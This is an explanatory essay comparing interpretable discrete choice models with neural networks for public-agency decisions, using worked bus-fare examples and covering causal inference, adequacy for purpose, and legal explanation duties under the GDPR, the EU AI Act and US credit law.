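# Choosing between an accurate neural network and an interpretable model when people must decide on the result

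## Background: two kinds of model and what it means to understand one

Public agencies often need to predict people's choices, such as how they will travel to work, which school they will apply to, or whether they will take up a subsidy. Analysts can use two main kinds of model for this, discrete choice models and neural networks. A discrete choice model is a statistical model that scores each option in a set and uses the scores to predict which one a person will pick. It has few parameters, and a person can understand what they mean. A neural network is far more flexible. It is built from layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and it makes few prior assumptions about how people decide. It often predicts somewhat better than a discrete choice model, but nobody can follow it from input to output. An analyst who has fitted both must choose which one to bring to the decision-makers.

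In *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, Small and Verhoef (2007) give three reasons for a city to study how travellers choose between car and bus. To plan a facility, the city must forecast how many people will use it. To set prices, it must estimate how users respond to them, and to judge whether a project is worthwhile, it must measure the benefits. The model that is best for one of these purposes may be bad for another.

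### The logit model

The economist Daniel McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, set out the model that transport analysts still commonly start from. It supposes that each traveller gives every option a score, its utility, and takes the option with the highest. The analyst observes only some of what matters to travellers, so utility has a part that the analyst can calculate, V, and a random part that covers everything else. In the simplest version V depends on time and cost:

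V = (time coefficient × minutes) + (cost coefficient × dollars)

If the random parts are independent across options and travellers, and follow a Gumbel distribution (which closely resembles the normal bell curve), the result is the multinomial logit, the most common discrete choice model. For the bus it gives:

P(bus) = exp(V_bus) / [exp(V_car) + exp(V_bus)]

With more options, an option's probability is still the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of these exponentials over all options.

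In this hypothetical example, the time coefficient is −0.03 per minute and the cost coefficient is −0.15 per dollar. The car trip takes 20 minutes and costs $6, and the bus trip takes 40 minutes and costs $2.

| Option | Time part | Cost part | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.5 |
| Bus | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.5 |

The bus is 20 minutes slower and $4 cheaper, and with these coefficients the two differences cancel. The model therefore predicts that about 500 of every 1,000 travellers who face these times and prices will take the bus. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient gives the value of travel time, which is how much a traveller would pay to save a unit of time. Here it is 0.03 / 0.15 = $0.20 a minute, or $12 an hour.

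Only differences in utility affect the probabilities. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of a course on travel mode choice, shows that adding the same amount to every utility cancels out of the formula. A $1 charge on every trip, by car or by bus, would therefore leave the probabilities at 0.5. Our example has no option of staying at home, which a real city might want to add before relying on this result. A change in utility has the most effect on people who are close to indifferent, like the invented travellers here. In a three-option example from the same chapter, raising the utility of driving alone by 1.5 lifts its probability from 0.21 to 0.55 in the middle of the range, but only from 0.84 to 0.96 near the top.

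In practice, analysts estimate the coefficients from records of actual or stated choices. They search for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. For the multinomial logit with a linear utility, this search has a single best answer, so two analysts with the same data and equation should get the same coefficients.

The equation itself can still be wrong. Ten extra minutes may matter more on a long trip than on a short one, and a straight-line equation cannot represent that. The formula is even more restrictive, because it does not let the ratio of two options' probabilities depend on any third option. Suppose a second company starts an identical bus service. The formula now gives each of the three options a third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third, although no driver has a new reason to leave the car at home. Analysts can fix this with methods such as the nested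 logit, which groups similar options together, but they have to think of doing so.

### What a neural network changes

A neural network for choices usually keeps the exponential formula but replaces the equation that calculates the utilities. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, point out that the last step of such a network is this same formula, which machine learning researchers call softmax, and that its inputs can serve as utilities.

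In the logit, the analyst writes V as a weighted sum. In a network, the inputs (times, costs, incomes, ages) go into a first layer of units. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and, in the common design, replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on, until a final weighted sum produces a utility for each option. Replacing negative values with zero is a nonlinear step, and it makes the network flexible. For example, a unit that stays at zero until a trip passes 30 minutes and then rises lets extra time weigh more heavily on long trips. With enough such units, even one layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Without the nonlinear step, the layers reduce to a single weighted sum, which is the linear logit again. *DeepLogit* (2025), a study of deep learning for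 transport policy, shows how to write a linear logit as a very simple network with a softmax output.

The two models are related, but they differ in how much freedom the analyst allows. The network that Wang and colleagues draw has 25 inputs, five options and seven layers of 100 units, which gives nearly 64,000 numbers to estimate, while the car-and-bus logit has two. The network has no single time coefficient, because the effect of another minute depends on all the other inputs. Fitting starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce quite different networks that predict about equally well.

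### Training data, test data and overfitting

A model's training data are the records an analyst fits it to. Any sample contains accidents, such as the few people in the survey who took the bus only because their car was at the garage. A model with enough freedom can overfit, which means that it fits these accidents as closely as real habits and so predicts the survey very well but other travellers badly. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding overfitting as one reason choice modellers prefer few parameters, along with easier interpretation and more stable estimates.

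To detect overfitting, the analyst sets aside some records, called the test data, before fitting the model and then scores the model on them. The accuracy gap between two models is the difference in their predictive performance on the same unseen data, using the same measure. An analyst who tries many network designs needs a third portion of the data to compare them, because using the test data to pick the best design would make it part of the training data. With small samples, analysts often divide the data into, say, five parts, fit the model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. These methods all estimate performance on new records from the same source, so the estimate may not hold for a city that has just changed its fares.

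Statisticians divide the avoidable part of a model's error in two. Approximation error is the distance between the truth and the best function the model could represent. Estimation error is the distance between that best function and the one a limited sample yields. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: A Statistical Learning Theory Perspective* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a companion study by much the same research group, used simulated travellers to show the trade-off between the two errors. The researchers wrote the rule that generated the travellers' choices, so they could measure how far each model was from it. They compared a two-option logit with a five-layer network on samples from 100 to 1 million.

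When the simulated choices followed a linear logit, the logit model had the right equation and did slightly better than the network, which needed about 10,000 observations to come close to the lowest possible error. When the true rule also contained squared terms, the network did better even in fairly small samples. The logit stopped improving at about 1,000 observations because its equation lacked those terms, while the network kept improving up to 100,000 or more. In a third simulation, the researchers also hid some of the relevant variables from both models. Neither could then match the true rule with any amount of data, but the network still did better.

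The result is less damaging to the logit than it looks, because the simulated analyst used only straight lines. A real analyst who suspected a curve could have added squared terms. The second simulation measures how much worse the logit performs when nobody questions its equation.

Researchers disagree about how much data a neural network needs. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, cites guidance of at least 50 observations for each weight in the network. Its own network has 2,353 weights and would need almost 118,000 observations, but the planned survey will supply only several thousand comparisons for each group of respondents. The project concluded that it could not estimate even the neural part of the model with that much data. By the same rule, the simulated network just described, with about 50,000 weights, would have needed 2.5 million observations,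 yet it came close to the best possible error with 10,000. Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that the size of the weights limits estimation error more tightly than their number does, and an analyst can keep weights small by penalising large ones during fitting. This is a good reason not to apply the rule of 50 mechanically. But real travellers don't follow a tidy rule as simulated ones do, so 10,000 observations is probably too few for a survey with dozens of variables, and a city with 2,000 responses has too little data by either standard.

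### Where the supposed trade-off comes from

People often speak of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, traces this idea to the set of candidate functions that analysts choose before searching for the one that best fits the data. Economists start with a small set of functions whose structure they can interpret, while machine learning researchers start with a very large set. A neural network's set includes the linear logit, so the best function in that set must be at least as close to the truth as the best linear logit.

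This argument concerns the best function in each set, which an analyst with a limited sample may not find. It also doesn't show how much closer to the truth the larger set gets. If the truth lies near the small set, the analyst loses almost no accuracy by using that set. Liang cites several laboratory studies, on choices between lotteries and on cooperation in repeated games, in which simple economic models predicted nearly as well as flexible algorithms. Some problems involve a real trade-off and others almost none, and an analyst can learn which kind the city has only by measuring.

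### What it means to understand a model

Four different properties tend to go under the name of understanding, and a model can have one without the others.

An interpretable model is one whose own structure and parameters a person can read and check. In the invented logit, for example, both coefficients are negative, as they should be, since people dislike delay and expense. An analyst who saw a positive cost coefficient would know that something was wrong with the model and have some idea where to look, as *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) points out. But a logit with the wrong equation will still produce a figure such as $12 an hour. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that the coefficients mean what they appear to mean only if the model and the theory behind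 it are correct.

People can also check a model's readable parts for errors that its overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway opened around San Francisco, McFadden's team used a choice model to forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus.

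A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the opaque model's predictions in the neighbourhood of a single case. SHAP divides one prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds across the possible combinations of the others. Economists can also compute familiar economic quantities from a network. Wang and colleagues compute a value of travel time by measuring how the choice probability changes with a little more time and dividing by how it changes with a little more cost. This ratio varies from traveller to traveller in the network, whereas in the logit it is the same for everybody. The population averages were plausible, but Aboutaleb and colleagues observe that the results for some individuals were absurd, with options that grew more attractive as their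 price rose and values of time that were infinite. The explanation was useful because it exposed a fault, but the network's weights did not show what caused it.

The term "interpretable" can be confusing here. In the simulation study, Wang and colleagues define "interpretation loss" as the distance between the true choice probabilities and the estimated ones, and conclude that the network is usually the more interpretable model. They are right by that definition, but it measures whether the function is correct, and a correct function may still be impossible for a person to read.

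Transparency, in the sense that matters to a public body, means that others can inspect the model's equations, code, data and estimated values. Some authors, including Aboutaleb and colleagues, use the word for what is here called interpretability. If a consultancy keeps a two-coefficient logit confidential, the model is interpretable but not transparent. Publishing all 64,000 weights of a network makes it transparent but does not make it interpretable. Choice modellers typically rebuild one another's models from the published equations, according to van Cranenburgh and colleagues, while machine learning researchers share blocks of software and may know little about how the lowest blocks work, which they offset with strict rules on replication and shared test data.

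The last property, being actionable, belongs to the output. An output is actionable if it tells the decision-maker what changing a policy lever would do. A lever is anything the decision-maker controls, such as a fare, a tax or the number of buses. A SHAP value for the bus fare describes how much the fare contributed to a prediction. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* that a planner considering a fare cut wants to know how many people would ride if the fare changed, which is a different question, and that the same data can give the two questions different answers.

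Interpretable models can also mislead people about the effect of a change. Aboutaleb and colleagues borrow an example about hotels. Hotels raise their prices in high season, when they are full, so a model with a single readable coefficient, fitted to prices and occupancy, would imply that a tax on rooms fills hotels. Yun and colleagues make a similar point about logit models in transport. Richer households tend to own more cars, so an analyst who raises income in the model and holds car ownership fixed leaves out the households that would respond by buying a car.

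## Stating what the model is for

The measure an analyst uses to compare two models can decide which one wins. If a city tests a logit and a neural network on last year's trips, it learns which one better predicts trips like last year's. That may be of little use to a council that wants to know what a lower bus fare would do. The analyst should therefore write down the purpose before fitting either model. An analyst who chooses the measure afterwards may, perhaps without noticing, pick one that favours the model they already prefer.

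The wording needs care because people use "predict" for different tasks. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, a tutorial for researchers, describes a review of sports science papers that claimed to predict performance, talent or injury. The reviewers found that the vast majority had analysed associations instead. A council that asks for a prediction about fares and ridership might want to know next month's passenger numbers or how a fare cut would change ridership, and one model may not supply both.

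### Prediction, extrapolation and intervention

Aboutaleb and colleagues separate three questions that someone might put to a model of choices:

1. Prediction: what will people choose under conditions that the data already cover?
2. Extrapolation: what would they choose at values that nobody has observed?
3. Intervention: what would they choose if somebody stepped in and set a value?

Suppose the fares in a city's records range from $1.50 to $2.50. Forecasting next month's passengers at the current $2 fare is prediction. The best model for this is the one with the lowest error on records left out of training, because those records come from the same conditions as the trips being forecast. Aboutaleb and colleagues consider machine learning an excellent candidate here, as long as nobody needs to interpret the model.

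Predicting demand at a $5 fare from records of fares around $2 is extrapolation. Those records barely constrain a flexible curve at $5, so the analyst needs a model that theory restricts over the whole range, for instance by requiring demand to fall as price rises. The logit's straight-line utility does this. But theory supports the direction of the response much better than its size, and a straight line can still be badly wrong about how many riders would stop riding at $5.

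Predicting the effect of an intervention is a separate problem, even at a fare already in the data. Aboutaleb and colleagues use an example from the economist Charles Manski, in which an observer sees a person and a mirror image move together. A model of this association correctly predicts that the image moves whenever the person does. But it also implies that if someone smashes the mirror, the person will stop moving. More observations would not correct this error, because several causal explanations fit the same data equally well. The analyst has to assume what causes what, or run an experiment.

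Researchers disagree about whether a discrete choice model already contains that assumption. According to van Cranenburgh and colleagues, choice modellers regard their models as causal because behavioural theory supplies the direction of cause, and therefore as suitable for forecasting the effects of policies beyond the observed data. Yun and colleagues object that analysts usually fit a logit to observational records, as they would a neural network, and that a good fit does not identify the effect of an intervention in either case.

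The objection seems right, but the logit still has an advantage because its equation shows which causal assumptions the analyst has made. The equation cannot make those assumptions true, but it lets others challenge them. How the data arose may matter more than the type of model. If the city had set fares at random across similar routes, a network fitted to the results could answer the fare question better than a logit fitted to ordinary records, in which fares may be high because a route is popular.

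### Umbrellas and rain dances

Policymakers do not always need to know about causes. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, a person needs to know only the chance of rain, since the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, they need to know whether dancing causes rain.

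They express the difference in an equation. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action. Its size depends on Y (an umbrella is worth more in heavy rain), so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The part in brackets is the benefit from changing the outcome, and ∂Y/∂X₀ is the causal effect of the action on Y. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the rain, so its causal effect is zero, while a rain dance has no direct benefit and could only help by causing rain.

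Many policies involve both. In the previous section's invented example, 500 of every 1,000 travellers took the bus at a $2 fare. If the city cuts the fare to $1, it loses $1 on each of those 500 riders, or $500. With the same coefficients, the probability of taking the bus rises from 0.5 to 0.537, so 37 new riders pay $1 each. The city's revenue falls by $463, from $1,000 to $537. An accurate forecast of current ridership is enough to calculate the $500 loss, but the $37 gain is correct only if the cost coefficient measures what a fare change would cause.

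Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. The benefits of surgery take months to appear, so an operation on someone who will soon die is painful and futile. In a sample of 7.4 million people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, 98,090 had such an operation in 2010, and 4.2% of them died between one and twelve months later. The researchers predicted these deaths from 3,305 variables in earlier insurance claims. They simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at medium risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but it would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

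That is nearly four postponements for every futile operation avoided. A more accurate model would improve the ratio, but someone would still have to judge what ratio is acceptable. The example also depends on a causal judgement. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Although this was purely a prediction problem, they used a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients rather than a neural network.

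An umbrella problem can also turn into a causal one once people act on the forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a study of medical prediction models, concludes that hospitals should judge such models mainly by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes, and less by their predictive performance. Similarly, in transport, a city could withdraw buses from routes with low forecast ridership, which would reduce ridership there and make the forecasts look accurate.

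### Why the correct model may predict worse

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of modelling in research. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal hypotheses. Predictive modelling uses a model or algorithm to predict new observations. Descriptive modelling summarises data compactly without relying much on causal theory.

Shmueli lists four differences between explaining and predicting. An explanatory model represents a cause, while a predictive one needs only an association. Researchers build the explanatory model from theory and often build the predictive one from the data. They use the explanatory model to test hypotheses they already hold, and the predictive one to look ahead. The last difference concerns error. For squared error, the expected error on a new case has three parts:

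expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model can remove. Bias (from a wrong equation) and variance (from a limited sample) correspond roughly to the approximation and estimation errors of the previous section. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, while one who wants to predict tries to minimise the sum of squared bias and variance. The second researcher will accept a wrong equation if it makes that sum smaller.

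Suppose noise adds 20 units of error to any model. A model with the correct equation has no bias, but a small survey leaves its many coefficients uncertain, which adds 9 units of variance. A simpler model that omits a real influence has 4 units of squared bias and 2 of variance. Its expected error is 26, compared with 29 for the correct model.

Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's coefficients are right. Even when the purpose is only prediction, the neural network is not automatically the better choice, because a logit known to be too simple may predict best when the survey is small.

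Shmueli suggests that people who want explanations can still use predictive models as benchmarks. If an explanatory model predicts far worse than a flexible one, it is probably missing something important, and if it comes close, further work may add little. A city could therefore fit a neural network only to check whether its logit model is missing anything, without ever showing the network to the council.

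### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Asking whether it is true makes little sense, because most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false. Climate scientists sometimes evaluate models this way. The conference paper *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

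Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if it achieves the purpose on that occasion. It is adequate for a type of use if it would very probably achieve the purpose whenever people used it that way. McFadden's forecast for the Bay Area railway was adequate in the first sense, but it was right partly for the wrong reasons, so its success is much weaker evidence that the model would be reliable for the next railway.

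In Parker's account, a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal, as well as on how the model matches the thing it represents. A statement of purpose that covered all five might read: "To tell council officers by June, from the survey we already hold, whether cutting the bus fare from $2 to $1 would raise ridership on existing routes by more than a tenth." It is much easier to test a model against this purpose than against "to understand bus demand".

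Parker's main example is a computer model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which Haasnoot and colleagues built to screen and rank water policies up to the end of this century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, and fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme. The researchers also valued its transparency because they wanted to explore options with the people affected. Because they could not wait until 2100 to test the model, they compared it with past observations and asked experts whether its responses were plausible, for example whether changing the dikes reduced flood damage by a believable amount. Parker notes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough, and the same gap is likely in any evaluation that combines several kinds of evidence.

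One of Parker's examples of an inadequate model has equations that are very accurate but too complex for users to find the explanation in them. Critics might object that the users are at fault. Parker replies that the model is inadequate only for that use and may serve other people well. This is fair, but instead of replacing the model, the agency could train its staff or hire someone who can work with it.

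Another worry is that nobody can show a model is adequate for a demanding purpose. Parker suggests considering an easier purpose that is still of interest. For example, a city that cannot show its ridership forecast is accurate to within 5% may still be able to defend a ranking of three fare policies.

All this assumes that the people who build something know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when some people produce the data and others use them. Travel surveys have the same problem, since an agency may collect one for road planning and share it years later with an analyst who studies bus fares. That analyst needs to check both the survey and the model against the new purpose.

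### What users in public agencies need

*Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) lists five uses for explanations of a model, drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations. Its running example is a system that picks out the police officers most likely to be involved in an incident, such as unjustified force, in the next 12 months, so that the department can offer them counselling or training.

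| Use | Who needs it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | Signs that the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as information from after the event |
| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Policymakers, senior officials, regulators | An overall account, in familiar terms, of what raises and lowers the scores |
| Deciding whether to act on a case | Front-line staff | Reasons for one score that help them spot a wrong prediction |
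| Deciding how to act | Front-line staff | Factors behind the risk that help them choose a suitable response |
| Recourse | The person affected | Reasons they can dispute, and changes they could realistically make |

A senior police officer can make sense of "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but cannot use "positive first principal component of the arrest code", although a developer might be able to.

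Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a medical model that shows why developers and front-line staff need explanations. It rated pneumonia patients who also had asthma as being at low risk of death. These patients did tend to survive, because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, but the model had no information about that care. Its rating was a reasonable prediction as long as hospitals kept treating these patients the same way, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people.

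The list covers administering policy, where staff decide about one person or building at a time. A council setting a fare for everyone has no individual cases to override, and it mainly needs to know what effects the fare would have. Amarasinghe and colleagues also warn that typical explanations are not truly causal, so even staff choosing how to help one person must combine them with their own expertise. They found no convincing evidence, from real users doing a real task, that any explanation method improved decisions in any of the five uses.

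### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, to justify saying that no model is best for everything. The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. In a basic version, each case in a finite set has one of two outcomes, and a learning algorithm is any fixed rule that turns training data into predictions. The score is the share of wrong predictions on cases outside the training data. Every algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half when this score is averaged over all possible assignments of outcomes to cases, all weighted equally.

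Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of an algorithm that guesses on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on the mornings before. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not-tasty bowls. Any algorithm will make no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight sequences, every algorithm is right half the time.

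The result depends on how the analyst counts errors. Choice modellers usually score a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the option people chose, and the algorithms are no longer equal on this score. If both outcomes are equally likely, a forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens. A forecast of 90% receives a penalty of 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so its average penalty is 1.20, which is worse than that of the 50% forecast.

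It also depends on giving every possible world equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that nobody can learn from experience, and they see no reason to accept it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems are not a reason to adopt the assumption either. He takes them to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another must be assuming something about which problems occur in the world.

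Without equal weights, we can still make the weaker claim that any rule that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another rule does well. Even this may matter little in practice. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general preference for simplicity can succeed on all problems that have some structure. People's travel habits have plenty of structure, so one type of model may do better than others quite regularly. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) found that flexible models generally did better than the multinomial logit at recovering people's preferences in difficult choice tasks of the kind policy questions produce, though it left the models' interpretability to later work.

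### Different purposes, different measures of success

Wolpert's theorem fixes the measure of success and varies the world, whereas a city has one population of travellers and several purposes, each with its own measure of success. Suppose the city knew the exact probability of every choice under present conditions. No model could predict those choices better. But the probabilities would still be compatible with several accounts of what a fare cut would cause, and they would fill a table with millions of rows, which a councillor could not read.

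Models can rank differently even for two predictive purposes. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a programme that looks for lead hazards in homes, where 5% of all homes have a hazard, compared with 30% of those the model flags. With 1,000 homes and enough inspectors for 100, the model would find 30 of the 50 hazards, miss 20 and wrongly flag 70 homes, so it would classify 91% of homes correctly. A model that declared every home safe would classify 95% correctly but find no hazards. When inspectors are limited, the useful measure is the share of the model's highest-ranked homes that have hazards.

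The right measure can also depend on how widely people will use the model. Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be worth more than one that is very accurate in only one, because people can apply what they learn in one place to another. A transport ministry that advises 50 towns might reasonably choose a different model than a single city would.

The table below sets out some common purposes and the property that should decide between models for each.

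| Purpose | Question | Property that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting under present conditions | How many people will take the bus next month? | Accuracy on unseen records from the same conditions |
| Planning for untried conditions | What would happen at a $5 fare? | Defensible behaviour outside the range of the data |
| Setting a policy lever | How many riders would a $1 fare cut add? | A correct estimate of the causal effect |
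| Valuing a project | How much is a saved minute worth to travellers? | An unbiased ratio of the effects of time and cost |
| Targeting scarce help or inspections | Which 100 homes should inspectors visit first? | Share of correct cases at the top of the list |
| Letting people challenge a decision | Why did I get this result, and what could I change? | Reasons that match the model and that the person can use |
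| Checking a simpler model | Is the logit missing something important? | The lowest error that any model can reach on the same inputs |

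## What law and public accountability require of the model

A model can suit its purpose and still be unlawful to use. If a lender must give reasons for refusing credit, it cannot lawfully use a model for which it cannot give them, however accurate the model is or however much money it would save. An organisation therefore has to rule out models that would breach such legal duties before it compares the rest on accuracy.

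Some of these duties protect a person affected by a decision, and others protect the public. Suppose a city uses one model to decide which residents get a free bus pass and another to forecast ridership at a new fare. A resident who doesn't get a pass wants to know why, and what would have changed the result. The ridership forecast involves no decision about any one resident, but bus companies, campaigners or a court may want to inspect its data and assumptions. The city could meet one duty without the other if it explained every refusal well but kept the model secret, or published the whole model without helping the resident understand the refusal.

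Few of the rules mention interpretable models. For each rule, the city needs to know whether it must use such a model to comply, or whether documentation and a post-hoc explanation would be enough.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and rest solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

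A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

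The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from this duty. The explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

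Using an interpretable model is neither necessary nor sufficient to comply with the CJEU's ruling. A lender with a neural network could comply, because the court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Sending customers the coefficients of a logit model would probably not be enough.

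In the bus pass example, suppose the city uses a weighted sum that adds 0.02 points for each minute of the applicant's commute, and gives a pass to anyone who scores zero or more. A resident who scores −0.16 would have qualified with a commute eight minutes longer (0.16 / 0.02). With a network, staff would have to search for the answer by changing the commute and rerunning the model. The answer would be correct for the values they tried, but they could not assume that a still longer commute would also qualify. They would also have to choose which of many possible changes to report.

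The words "actually applied" matter for other post-hoc explanations. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the result that led to the refusal, and the company's account of equal weighting did not do so. An explanation that misdescribes the network would presumably fail for the same reason, and it is disputed whether methods such as SHAP describe a network faithfully.

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The law balances the right to an explanation against other people's rights, not against the model's accuracy.

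Having a person make the final decision may not remove the duty to explain it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A new EU directive goes further for consumer credit. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 borrowers have been able to request an explanation whenever their assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if that processing is not the sole basis. The same article describes research arguing that the most popular explanation methods cannot show people whether a decision about them was wrong. A lender could therefore comply with the law and still leave a customer unable to challenge the decision usefully.

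### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk because of how they are used. High-risk uses include certain ones in education, employment, credit assessment and public benefits. A model that helps allocate school places could be high-risk, but an ordinary forecast of bus ridership would not be. Three of the Act's articles affect the choice of model.

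| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The system's provider | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions covering accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | The provider, with measures for the user to carry out | Human overseers who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| 86 | The organisation using the system | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

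Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret the system's output, not the model itself, and the instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools and methods available to overseers, who would hardly need them if they could simply read the model. The better reading is that a provider may use a neural network if it supplies good documentation and tools that work. Article 86 is even less specific about the model, because it calls for an explanation of the decision and the system's part in it.

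Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed most of the high-risk duties. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review includes credit assessment in the first group.

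It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of August 2026 has not moved, which suggests that the right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in Chapter III. An agency should prepare explanations now, especially as the GDPR may require them anyway. If it expects to be using the model in 2028, it should also treat the postponed duties as limits today.

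### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the details in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act. The lender must accurately describe the factors it scored and may not leave out a principal reason. It must state a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

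The commentary doesn't require a particular method of selecting the reasons. One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for payment history, 10 for length of residence and 30 for income, and the averages for people who only just passed are 55, 18 and 27. The applicant is 15 points short on payment history and 8 short on length of residence, so the lender gives those two factors as the reasons.

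This method suits a model that adds up a separate score for each factor. A neural network has no such scores, so the lender must estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method. The commentary accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but similarity is hard to show without factor scores to compare against. The rule does not prohibit neural networks, but it is much easier to follow with an additive model.

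In its 2022 circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. It warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. It gave general reasons for all the withdrawals, including the burden of compliance and a plan to reduce enforcement (Federal Register, 2025).

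Lenders must still give reasons, because the Act and its regulation require them. The main changes to the regulation that took effect in July 2026 concern discrimination and special lending programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A lender that cannot identify its real reasons breaks the rule with or without the circular, although the federal government may now be less likely to act against the lender.

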